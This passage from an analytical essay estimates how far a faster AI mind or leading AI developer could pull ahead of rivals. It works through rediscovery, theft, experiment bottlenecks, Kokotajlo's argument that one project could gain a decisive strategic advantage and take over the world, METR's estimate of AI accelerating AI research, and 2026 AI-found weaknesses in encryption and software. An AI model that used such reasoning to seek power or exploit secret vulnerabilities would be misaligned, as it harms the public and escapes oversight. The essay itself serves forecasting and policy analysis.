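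A theory can also come so long before the equipment needed to test it that developing it sooner would hardly matter. Three groups published the Higgs mechanism in 1964, but physicists detected the particle it predicts only in 2012, after thousands of people had spent years building a giant collider. If someone had published the mechanism ten years earlier, they would probably have waited longer for the particle to be detected.

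Medicine has a similar constraint. A trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to last until enough untreated patients have had one. A faster mind could choose better drugs to test, which might avoid many failed trials, but each remaining trial would take as long as before.

Having more ideas does not remove this constraint. If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce while experiments take as long as before, untested hypotheses will pile up, and testing will limit progress more than it does now. A mind that was good at predicting which hypotheses would fail could shrink the backlog without running experiments, but somebody would still have to test the rest.

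Williams raises the wider concern that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If so, an AI that excels at proofs might help less in experimental fields, even at the stages that involve only thinking.

Better thinking can bring some discoveries forward even in experimental fields, because people overlook things in the results they already have. The two Pennsylvanians who filed away their X-ray pictures could have announced X-rays six years before Wilhelm Röntgen. More recently, in 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins as accurately as laboratory methods, which spared biologists many experiments. But AlphaFold had learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, which experimenters had spent about fifty years filling, and even a cleverer program would have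 had little to learn from without them.

### Which fields leave the most room

The table sorts kinds of work by how long humans are likely to take to make a discovery once it is feasible. The ranges are rough judgements, and some discoveries will fall well outside them.

| Kind of work | What it has to wait for | Likely room for a faster mind |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science | Earlier theorems, sometimes computing power | Decades for neglected problems, a year or two just after a new method appears |
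| Finding flaws in existing software | Nothing, once the code exists | Years, sometimes decades |
| Finding patterns in existing data | Someone to collect enough data | Years |
| Machines made from ordinary parts | Workshops and customers | Occasionally decades, though often with little to gain |
| New materials, chips and medicines | Repeated making and testing | Months to years, mostly from avoiding failed attempts |
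| Observations with a new instrument | The instrument | Months |

Much of the room for earlier discovery is in areas that give little power over rivals. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not help win a war, and a new weapon usually has to go through testing and production, where faster thinking helps least. Software flaws are the main exception, because an attacker can often use one soon after finding it.

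## How large a lead could a faster mind build up?

A faster mind's lead depends on its speed, how often other people rediscover its results, whether each result builds on the last, how much of the work consists of waiting, and whether anyone steals the results. Simple arithmetic shows how much each of these matters. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and rivals work at ordinary human speed unless otherwise stated.

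### One secret result

Suppose a mind makes a discovery and keeps it secret, and each year there is a constant chance *r* that someone else makes the same discovery. The lead then lasts 1/*r* years on average, or ten years if *r* is 10 percent.

Individual leads vary widely around that average. At 10 percent, nearly one in five ends within two years, while one in ten lasts longer than 22 years. The owner of a secret can't tell how long its lead will last, so it can't count on the lead for plans that take a decade.

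The formula doesn't include the finder's own speed. A mind a thousand times faster than its rivals is more certain to be first than one ten times faster, and it gets the result earlier. But once it has the result, the time until someone else finds it depends only on how hard other people are looking, so the main benefit of greater speed is more results.

### A hundred secret results

If the mind has 100 secret results and others rediscover 10 percent of those still exclusive each year, about 59 will be left after five years and 35 after ten. At 5.7 percent, the best-known figure for secret software flaws, about 75 will be left after five years and 56 after ten.

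A mind that keeps working also replaces the secret results it loses when rivals rediscover them. If it adds 100 secret results a year and rivals rediscover 10 percent of its stock each year, it will have about 650 after ten years. The stock eventually levels off at 1,000, where the mind gains and loses 100 a year. In general, the stock levels off at the number of new results per year divided by the rediscovery rate, so a mind that works twice as fast ends up with twice the stock.

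These totals slightly overstate the leader's advantage, because rivals rediscover popular ideas first and many of the obscure ones that remain will be useless, though a few may be very valuable.

On the other hand, a machine or a weapon may need several results. Suppose it needs ten, and rivals have a 10 percent chance per year of finding each. The chance that they have all ten within ten years is only about 1 percent, and on average they would wait nearly thirty years for the last one. But rivals who had seen the machine working would know roughly what they were missing, and could concentrate on it or find a way around it. Thirty years is therefore too long an estimate for anything its owner uses in public.

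### Results that build on each other

Rivals can look for independent results all at once, but they have to find results in order when each depends on the one before. Suppose rivals need a year for each step of such a chain and the faster mind needs a tenth of a year. The faster mind will finish 20 steps in two years and its rivals will finish them in 20, so its lead will be 18 years.

A mind that works *s* times as fast as its rivals gains *s* − 1 years of lead each year. The mind considered here is ten times as fast, so it gains nine.

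Over a chain of fixed length, going even faster adds little to the lead, because the lead can't exceed the time rivals take to finish. If rivals take 20 years to complete the 20 steps, a mind 100 times as fast would finish in about ten weeks and lead by 19.8 years. It would gain more from the extra speed by continuing past step 20, since it would reach step 200 in two years.

That assumes there is a step 200. If a technology allows only 20 useful improvements, rivals will eventually make all 20 and the lead will disappear. Rivals may also find another route, as Diffie and Hellman did when they reached GCHQ's results in a different order.

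### Work that cannot be hurried

So far we have assumed that the mind does everything faster, including the experiments. Suppose instead that each one-year step includes six months of experiments that no one can speed up. A mind that thinks 100 times as fast then needs 0.5 years for the experiments and 0.005 years for the thinking, or 0.505 years in all. It completes twenty steps in 10.1 years, so its lead is about 10 years instead of nearly 20. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace.

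Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the work takes a fixed time and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the pace rises by a factor of 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*). For the same chain of 20 steps, this gives the following leads:

| Share of each step that cannot be hurried | Lead if thinking is 10 times as fast | Lead if thinking is 100 times as fast | Limit on the overall pace |
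|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 years | 19.8 years | None |
| 10% | 16.2 years | 17.8 years | 10 times |
| 50% | 9 years | 9.9 years | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 years | 2 years | 1.1 times |

A lead of nine or ten years is still large, but when half the work is fixed, the mind takes ten or eleven years to build it. Rivals would have most of a decade to notice and respond, compared with two years at most if none of the work were fixed.

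The fixed share may be smaller than it looks. Suppose the rivals' six months of experiments consist of four trials, run one after another, and the first three fail. A mind that could predict the failures would run only the fourth trial and finish in six weeks. Each step would then take 0.13 years, and the lead after 20 steps would be more than 17 years. Anyone with four laboratories could save as much time by running all four trials at once, but neither method would shorten the trial that succeeds.

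### Leaks and theft

If a rival steals results instead of rediscovering them, the lead on those results shrinks to the time the rival needs to put them to use.

Suppose a rival steals all the work of the mind that built an 18-year lead in two years, and needs six months to make use of it. The lead on those 20 steps falls to six months. In that time, the mind completes five more steps, which its rivals will need five years to match unless they steal again. A single theft therefore removes most of the lead that exists at the time, but rivals have to keep stealing to keep the lead short.

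Theft can also end many leads at once. Suppose rivals rediscover 10 percent of the remaining secrets each year, and there is also a 20 percent chance each year that someone steals the whole collection. Of 100 secret results, an average of about 19 would still be exclusive after five years, but hardly any leader would have that number. About one in three would have escaped theft and still have around 59, and the others would have none.

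How long copying takes depends on what the thief has to build. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) gives the example of the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, but still took four more years to make its own because it had to produce the plutonium as well as learn the design. A stolen AI system is software, so a thief with enough computers could presumably run it within days, and would then have the faster mind itself as well as its results.

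### Short leads in fast times

Kokotajlo mentioned the bomb as part of a larger argument about what a lead of a given length is worth. He was responding to people who thought that AI progress would be gradual and spread over many projects. They often cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. In such a world, they argued, no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. (Hanson's objection to Bostrom was much the same.)

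Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture and argued that the conclusion didn't follow:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could probably have conquered them.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much as those 30 years.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.
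4. A leading project could keep one for a few years while progress speeds up.

He put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world, even in Christiano's scenario, at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo answered the point about everyone else combined with a simple model in which each project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets then has the most ideas, even if the others together discover far more than it does. The argument also depended on secrets lasting. Kokotajlo thought that spying and leaks would not speed up 10 or 100 times, because companies and governments would still consist of people. If rivals manage one big theft every five years, a leader working at the ordinary pace can build up at most five years' worth of secrets between thefts, but a leader working ten times faster can build up 50 years' worth. He also doubted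 that a project would have to sell its discoveries to stay in business. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its owner, Google's parent company, kept funding it.

He made an arithmetic slip. In his scenario, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he said would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and more than half of that range is below his 30-year mark.

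He later found a more serious mistake himself, in the fourth step, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then starts working ten times as fast, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year, and 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 3,000 to remain three years ahead.

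Kokotajlo compares two competing projects to identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. The cars represent projects that rely entirely on their own secrets. If the leader gets nine-tenths of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

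The earlier arithmetic on rediscovery gives the same answer. A stock of secrets levels off at the number of new secrets found per year divided by the rediscovery rate. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the leader finds secrets ten times as fast and its rivals rediscover them ten times as fast. The leader's stock stays the same size, and each secret lasts a tenth as long.

One of Kokotajlo's readers asked whether the power to dominate would depend on the lead in time rather than the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". If the lead in ideas is what counts, the leader with 300 secret ideas neither loses nor gains when the world speeds up. It still has three ordinary years' worth of ideas, and the first step of the argument required 30. A leader gains from a speed-up only to the extent that it speeds up more than its rivals.

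Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of months could be enough in a fast period, and that such leads are common. But he no longer claimed that the leader could easily keep one, so he gave up the argument as a whole. His one exception was a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of several years of fast progress, which he thought would probably be enough.

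The exception works in some cases. At ten times the ordinary pace, the world in the example produces 1,000 ideas a year, so after three years the company would have 900 secret ones, equal to nine years of the world's ordinary output. At 100 times the pace it would have 9,000, equal to 90 years and far more than Kokotajlo's 30. These figures hold only if nobody rediscovers any of the secrets. Suppose instead that rivals would rediscover each secret at a rate of 10 percent a year at the ordinary pace, and that the speed-up makes this 10 or 100 times as fast. The company's stock would then level off at about 300 ideas in both cases, or three years of ordinary output. So Kokotajlo's exception holds only if most of the company's secrets would each take rivals many decades of ordinary research to find.

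### A century of progress in a decade

Christiano's figure of 10 to 100 times was a slogan, but others have tried to calculate how fast progress might become. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

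MacAskill and Moorhouse measure research effort by the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution. Human effort grows by about 4 percent a year. In early 2025, by their estimate, AI models at a given level of ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that AI systems will collectively match human researchers within two decades. Once they did, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

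Progress grows more slowly than research effort. Advances in each field take more work as researchers use up the easier ones, and people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress in that time, which is a little less than doubling every year.

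They then consider two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers:

- **Conservative.** Training runs have stopped getting bigger, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement in its own software. Research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. By their formula this gives more than 300 years of progress.
- **Aggressive.** Training runs keep growing and the cycle of self-improvement takes off, which they think is about as likely as not. Effort grows 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold over the decade.

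The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the 600 up to 1,000 and multiply by ten. The conservative scenario still exceeds the resulting target of 10,000 by a factor of a thousand.

This is the weakest part of the estimate, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for time spent waiting. Extra thinking can't do that in the calculation where each step needs six months of fixed experiments. If half of all research time were fixed in this way, ten million times as much thinking would produce 20 years of progress in a decade, not 300.

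MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and subjects that rely on simulation could advance far enough to make up a century's worth of progress even if medicine stands still. This is a reasonable answer about total progress, but it is less helpful to a party that wants power over its rivals, because a century of progress in mathematics may not provide a better missile. Their other replies are more useful here. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the best experiments and reanalysing old data, and there would be a strong incentive to build more laboratories and eventually staff them with robots. Better planning offers the same gain as running only the trial that succeeds, and this applies to missiles too.

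A century in a decade is also an estimate for the whole world, so it doesn't show how large a lead any one party would have. A party that made all that progress alone while everyone else continued at the old pace would be 90 years ahead at the end of the decade, but nobody would be ahead if everyone shared in the progress equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. On that timetable, the Soviet Union would have had its own bomb about five months after the Americans instead of four years.

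### How much AI is speeding up AI research

A speed-up should appear first in AI research, since the people who build the systems can use them at once. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident the following month. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13th and November 18th, and that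 Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

The two statements are compatible if AI is doing much of the work but the whole process is not yet much faster. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them. But neither article gives a figure for the speed-up, and the number of models a company releases is a poor measure of progress, especially when all four belong to the same generation. The October report is better evidence about Google.

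The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work inside the company from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

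*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasons for caution. Other ways of analysing the tests give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so nobody knows how well the result applies to messier work. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration.

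Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This was a deliberate attempt to protect a lead. Anthropic evidently sells access to its models while keeping its methods secret, although Hanson argued that a project which kept its improvements secret would give up the income from selling them.

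Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) The reasoning goes as follows:

1. AI models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
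2. To find better methods, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If both inputs matter equally and the computing power is unchanged, progress rises with the square root of labour. Methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast then require 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain. If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain for researchers has only doubled the pace of research, because experiments slow it down.

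How much further the pace could rise depends on how experiments limit it. In the calculation with fixed waiting times, if thinking twelve times as fast only doubles the pace, then about 45 percent of the work cannot be sped up. The pace could then never exceed about 2.2 times normal, and Anthropic would already be close to that limit. Cotra's model has no such limit. With a hundred times as much labour and the same computing power, methods would improve ten times as fast until good ideas became harder to find.

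METR's findings favour Cotra's model for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too. He also notes that anyone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

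In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project estimate from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. They now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring an AI system so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

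The METR report is the largest single reason for these forecasts, so they are not separate evidence of a speed-up. They also extend a trend that is about a year old. Still, they rely on several methods. Simple extrapolations of the recent trend put the arrival of the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, even without assuming any further speed-up from automation.

Full automation has not arrived yet. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. That doesn't contradict METR, because AI can double the pace of research long before it can do all of it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so it may get harder to tell how far away full automation is.

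Such speed-ups would still produce only modest leads. By the earlier formula, a company that works at twice its rivals' pace gains one year of lead for every year it works. At 1.4 times their pace it gains about five months, and at 1.1 times about five weeks. A company at twice the pace would need 18 years to build the lead that a mind ten times as fast could build in two.

The lead grows faster if the acceleration compounds, as Cotra thinks it could. If a company worked at twice the ordinary pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, it would make 14 years of progress in three years. It would then be 11 years ahead, provided that its rivals had no similar AI during that time.

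## Would rivals with similar AI systems get there at the same time?

Most of the calculations so far compare one fast mind with rivals who work at human speed. But multiple discoveries happen among comparable researchers. Frank Whittle had a rival in Hans von Ohain because both men knew the same physics and wanted to build the same engine. A superhuman mind's comparable rivals would be other superhuman minds, and several companies are building AI systems with similar chips and methods and much of the same training text. These systems could all far outpace human researchers and still stay roughly level with one another. In that case, the sceptic would be wrong about how much an exceptional mind adds, but still right that no single one gets far ahead.

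### The cryptography findings of 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5th that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the encryption that keeps internet traffic secure. The flaws are in the mathematics and were there from the start, so nobody had to wait for a new instrument or new software to find them. Yet no one had published them before the two companies found weaknesses within what they called "recent months".

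The companies have withheld the exact dates, but news reports narrow the range. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks between the US government and the companies that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. If both discoveries fell between June and early December, they were at most about six months apart and possibly only days apart.

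It is also unclear whether the companies found the same thing, since they said only that each had found weaknesses. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke of a single discovery, which he called new and valid, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. But he may have been speaking loosely, or describing only part of what the Americans had told him. If the companies found different weaknesses, this was not strictly a multiple discovery, and each may have had a lead on its own result until both told the government.

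Outsiders know even less about how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. So they may have been ahead in knowledge without having a usable attack.

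They used the lead for defence by telling the US government, restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their most capable models. They had expected to move their own systems to newer encryption standards, which do not share the weaknesses, in several years' time, but brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. On December 2nd the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

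The case supports both sides. Sceptics can point out that the two best-known AI companies had similar findings at nearly the same time, so neither could have counted on being alone for long. Google was not far behind, if VandeHei is right. But nobody outside this small group seems to have had the findings, apart from the governments that learned of them from the companies or from each other. Thousands of academic cryptographers published nothing similar.

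An intelligence agency may have found the weakness first. Whitehouse's centre is part of GCHQ, which kept public-key cryptography secret for over twenty years, and an agency that already knew about a weakness would have had good reason to call it new. The alarm at the NSA, which VandeHei also describes, is no better evidence that the weakness was new, because the agency would have been alarmed either to learn of an unknown weakness or to learn that companies had found one it was already using.

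The two companies nearly tied because both test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them, and both had just built models capable of making these discoveries. The time between the discoveries therefore depended mostly on how far apart the companies were in building such models.

### Duplicate reports of software flaws

The cryptography case is only one example, and the companies have kept most of it secret. Software flaws provide many more, because maintainers of free software have to read every report and notice when two are about the same flaw.

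Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, the operating system behind most of the world's servers, described the change in a message that Willison (2026) quotes. About two years earlier, the private security list for the kernel (the core of Linux) received two or three reports a week. Over the next year that rose to perhaps ten a week, and the additional reports were worthless and written by AI. From the start of 2026 the list received five to ten a day, and most were correct. The maintainers also began to see daily cases of two people reporting the same flaw, which Tarreau called "something that never happened before".

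Other maintainers also received duplicate reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email discussion among security specialists, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw in the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, estimated in the same discussion that people had reported "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs more than once, while the invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways. In new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the maintainers wrote that flaws found with AI come in from several researchers at once, "often on the same day". The shortest precise interval is in *AI is breaking two vulnerability cultures*, where the programmer Jeff Kaufman describes a flaw that two people reported within nine hours of each other.

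Samba's third is well above the rates from before AI. Herr and colleagues found that two or more parties had reported 12.7 percent of the flaws they studied, and 21.9 percent of those in Android. (RAND's yearly figure for secret flaws was 5.7 percent.) But these comparisons are rough:

- Bagnall gave an impression, not a count, and didn't say what period it covered.
- Herr and colleagues had to correct their count for false duplicates, and nobody has done the same for Samba.
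- RAND studied flaws that their owner was hiding, while the maintainers were trying to fix theirs as fast as they could.
- The projects are different, and some kinds of software attract far more searchers than others.

The number of kernel reports also matters, and it rose more than tenfold in two years. Coincidences grow much faster than reports, because each new report can match any earlier one. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find. Ten random reports have about a 1 in 22 chance of containing a matching pair, whereas 100 will contain about five on average. So duplicates could have gone from almost unknown to common just because more people were looking.

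But volume doesn't easily explain why so many duplicates arrive on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Two people who give the same model the same code are hardly independent searchers. Jacob Bachmeyer, also in the email discussion, went further, arguing that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. The kernel maintainers have adopted a similar policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, the new documentation requires people to report such flaws in the open.

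Maintainers lose little by assuming that others have already found the same flaw, but the assumption exaggerates how much searchers overlap. If a third of the valid flaws reported in Samba were reported more than once, the other two-thirds were reported only once, and some flaws will not have been reported at all. If the reports had fallen at random on equally findable flaws, nearly half of all the flaws would still be unreported. Because some flaws are harder to find than others, the true share is probably higher. Someone who secretly collected flaws with the same tools as everyone else would see others report the obvious ones within days, but could keep many of the rest secret for much longer.

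Most duplicate reports of flaws come from models that anyone can use. If a company has a better model that it hasn't released, the public can't search with it, so the company's rivals in finding the hardest flaws are the few other companies with equally good models.

### How far apart the developers are

If two companies ask the same question, the leader's advantage is roughly the time its rival takes to catch up with an equally good model. Suppose the rival gets that model six months after the leader, and such a model takes a month on average to find a particular result. The leader will then find it about six months earlier on average. A faster model shortens both searches but doesn't change the time between the two discoveries.

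Since about 2023, rival AI companies have mostly matched each other's best models within a few months to a year or so. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months the public had no model comparable to the company's best. Google and Anthropic then took roughly nine months to a year to release models of similar ability. The next big step took less time to match. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computers could run it.

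Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap could now be longer or shorter, because this figure is an average and predates the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

The estimate also compares released models. If an American company keeps its best model to itself for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one seven months later, the real gap depends on how long the Chinese company waited to release its model. The gap is eleven months if it released the model immediately, and seven if it also waited four months. Outsiders rarely know how long either company waited.

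Released models may not show how close rivals are. METR saw signs of faster progress at Anthropic that were much less visible in released models, but it had no similar access to Anthropic's rivals. A company that seems six months behind, judging by its released models, may have caught up or fallen further behind. The cryptography findings are some of the best evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI were close in late 2026, because they came from models that neither company had released yet.

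Gaps of this size between the leading developers are short compared with the fourteen to sixteen years that IBM stayed ahead of the public on differential cryptanalysis. But someone without a comparable model could still be many years behind, since they would have to find each result at human speed.

### What shortens the gaps

Developers close much of the gap with rivals by learning from them. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model the following year, and eventually for models that overtook Google's. Employees also take what they know to other companies. Several former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and even if they took no documents, they knew which approaches had worked.

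A rival can also use *distillation*, which means sending a better model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The copy is usually somewhat weaker, but it costs far less than repeating the original research. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. Distillation only works on a model that the rival can question, so each time a developer releases a model, it makes catching up easier for its rivals.

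A rival could steal a discovery even if the companies never release it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work on cryptography and use it to make progress of its own. The companies are responsible for their own security, and *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. A thief might need only a few documents to get the findings, but one who stole the model could also use it to make other discoveries.

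A rival sometimes needs only a hint to make the same discovery. Kaufman describes how Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient and shared a better patch the same day. Kim published the patch, as is usual, but told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. Somebody else noticed the change and worked out its importance. Bagnall warns that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack, so this kind of copying is getting faster.

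The same could happen in cryptography. The companies named no algorithms, but they revealed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. Anyone with a similarly capable model now knows there is something to find, a certainty that outsiders studying DES lacked. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods. A rival might start with that list, although the agency did not say that anyone had weakened those methods, and none of them is approved for US national security systems.

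### What lengthens the gaps

A developer can protect its lead by disclosing less, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. Since the cryptography findings, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unlike most secrecy, this also makes rediscovery less likely, because many people who might find the same weakness would be using one of these companies' models to look for it. The safeguards don't stop people who have good models of their own.

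*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Faisal, Geo News, 2026) reports that the NSA may impose sweeping limits on this research, according to two people familiar with the matter. The plans include security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users can do and a first look at significant findings for the agency. Under the last proposal, a company would have no lead over the government because it would have to share its discoveries at once, although both might be ahead of everyone else.

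But restrictions on the leader can also help its rivals. The NSA asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had agreed, but the later Reuters report says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused. If a company six months ahead stops working on a problem for six months and its rival doesn't, the rival catches up on that problem. The companies made a similar point in their statement, saying that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the view that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

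These companies have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions. Their argument also depends on how close the other laboratories are. A six-month pause would erase little of a five-year lead over the nearest one, but could erase nearly all of a seven-month lead.

Two developers with the same model can progress at different speeds if one has more computing power. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Suppose a rival steals a model but has only a tenth as many chips, so it can run only a tenth as many copies. If a search takes the leader a month and splits evenly among copies, it will take the rival ten months. This may matter especially for cryptography, because the companies thought that turning their progress into an actual break would take a great deal of computing. A rival that stole the mathematics might still lack the computing power to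 use it, much as the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after learning how to build the bomb.

When AI speeds up AI research, developers who follow the same path six months apart stay six months apart, like Kokotajlo's two cars, although those months contain more and more research. The gap in time grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rival at the same moment. If the leader works at twice the ordinary pace and its rival at one and a half times, the leader gains about four months for each year it works. The leader could be faster because it has more chips or because its better model already does more of the research. Distillation, theft and staff moves tend to narrow the gap.

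### When the leader has company

When a rival's models are only months behind, it makes sense to treat the leading developer as one of several similar searchers for results that everyone knows to be valuable. Both will use their newest models on obvious targets, such as widely used software and cryptography, and the follower will reach most of the same results about as many months later as its models are behind. If the leader needs longer than that to turn a result into something useful, it gains little over this rival. For example, if the leader is six months ahead and a device takes seven months to build, the rival would start building before the leader finished and have its own device six months after the leader.

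The comparison works less well for questions that only the leader thinks to ask. Even models with the same training will pursue different projects if their owners give them different goals, just as the research of Allied and German scientists diverged during the First World War. A rival with an equally capable model might take years to ask the same question. However, models trained on much the same text may choose similar questions if developers let them decide what to investigate. The duplicate software reports show how similar the results can be when people give similar tools the same code, but not whether two models free to choose their research would pick the same topics.

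The leader is also closer to being alone when its rivals can't copy its model, have far fewer chips, or have stopped while it continues. A two-year gap between otherwise similar developers would be enough by itself, because the leader would face only weaker systems and human researchers during that time. The longer lead times calculated for a single fast mind would then apply.

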